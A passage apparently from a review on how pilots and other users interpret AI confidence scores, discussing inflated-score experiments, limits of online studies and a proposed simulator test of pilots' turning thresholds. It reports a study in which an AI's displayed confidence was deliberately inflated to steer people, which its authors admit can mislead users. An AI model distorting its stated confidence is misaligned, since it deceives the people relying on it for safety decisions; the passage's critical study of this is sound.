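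Inflating a confidence score can also push a risk below the user's action threshold. Suppose a detector gives an 80% chance that a speck is not an aircraft and a 20% chance that it is. With α = 1 and β = 1, the displayed confidence in "no aircraft" rises to 92%, which leaves 8% for an aircraft. A pilot whose threshold for turning is a 10% chance of an aircraft should turn at the true 20% but would hold course at the displayed 8%. Vodrahalli and colleagues optimised their scores for accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake equally.

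They agree that the modified AI can mislead its users, and state that the method is not suitable for practical use. They aimed to show that designers should consider how people respond to advice. In aviation, an inflated score would also be hard to reconcile with EASA's objective that explanations be valid. A designer who wants pilots to act on weak detections can lower the alert threshold and tell them why, without changing the probability.

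### From online volunteers to trained operators

The online experiments are most useful for showing what mistakes people can make with a confidence score, but they are a poor guide to how often trained operators will make them.

None of the online experiments on income, rain, loans, dots or inflated advice penalised one kind of mistake more than the other. In the income task, for example, every wrong answer cost 2 cents. People had no reason to act on a score of 0.2, so these experiments can't show whether a pilot would. Most also set no time limit, and most participants had no special knowledge of the task.

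Experienced professionals still have some difficulty with confidence displays. Shift planners misread ranges in a display about their own work, and clinicians took longer when scores were low. Experience may help operators notice when a score conflicts with the situation, but can also make them rely on their own first impression.

Of these studies, McGuirl and Sarter's is the closest to the situation of a pilot using a traffic detector. Its participants were experienced pilots who had to fly the aircraft while using the aid, and confidence information that changed over time improved their actions as well as their beliefs. But the study involved only 30 people, one simulated aid and a danger that the pilots knew they would meet repeatedly, whereas on an ordinary flight a warning may come after hours without incident.

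Engineers could measure pilots' thresholds in a simulator by showing detections with calibrated scores from 0.05 to 0.95, at a realistic rate and mixed with other work, and recording when pilots look out and when they turn. If the correct threshold for turning is 0.1 but pilots turn only one time in ten at a score of 0.2, they are taking a low score to mean that no aircraft is there. Training or a different display might correct this, and repeating the test would show whether it had.
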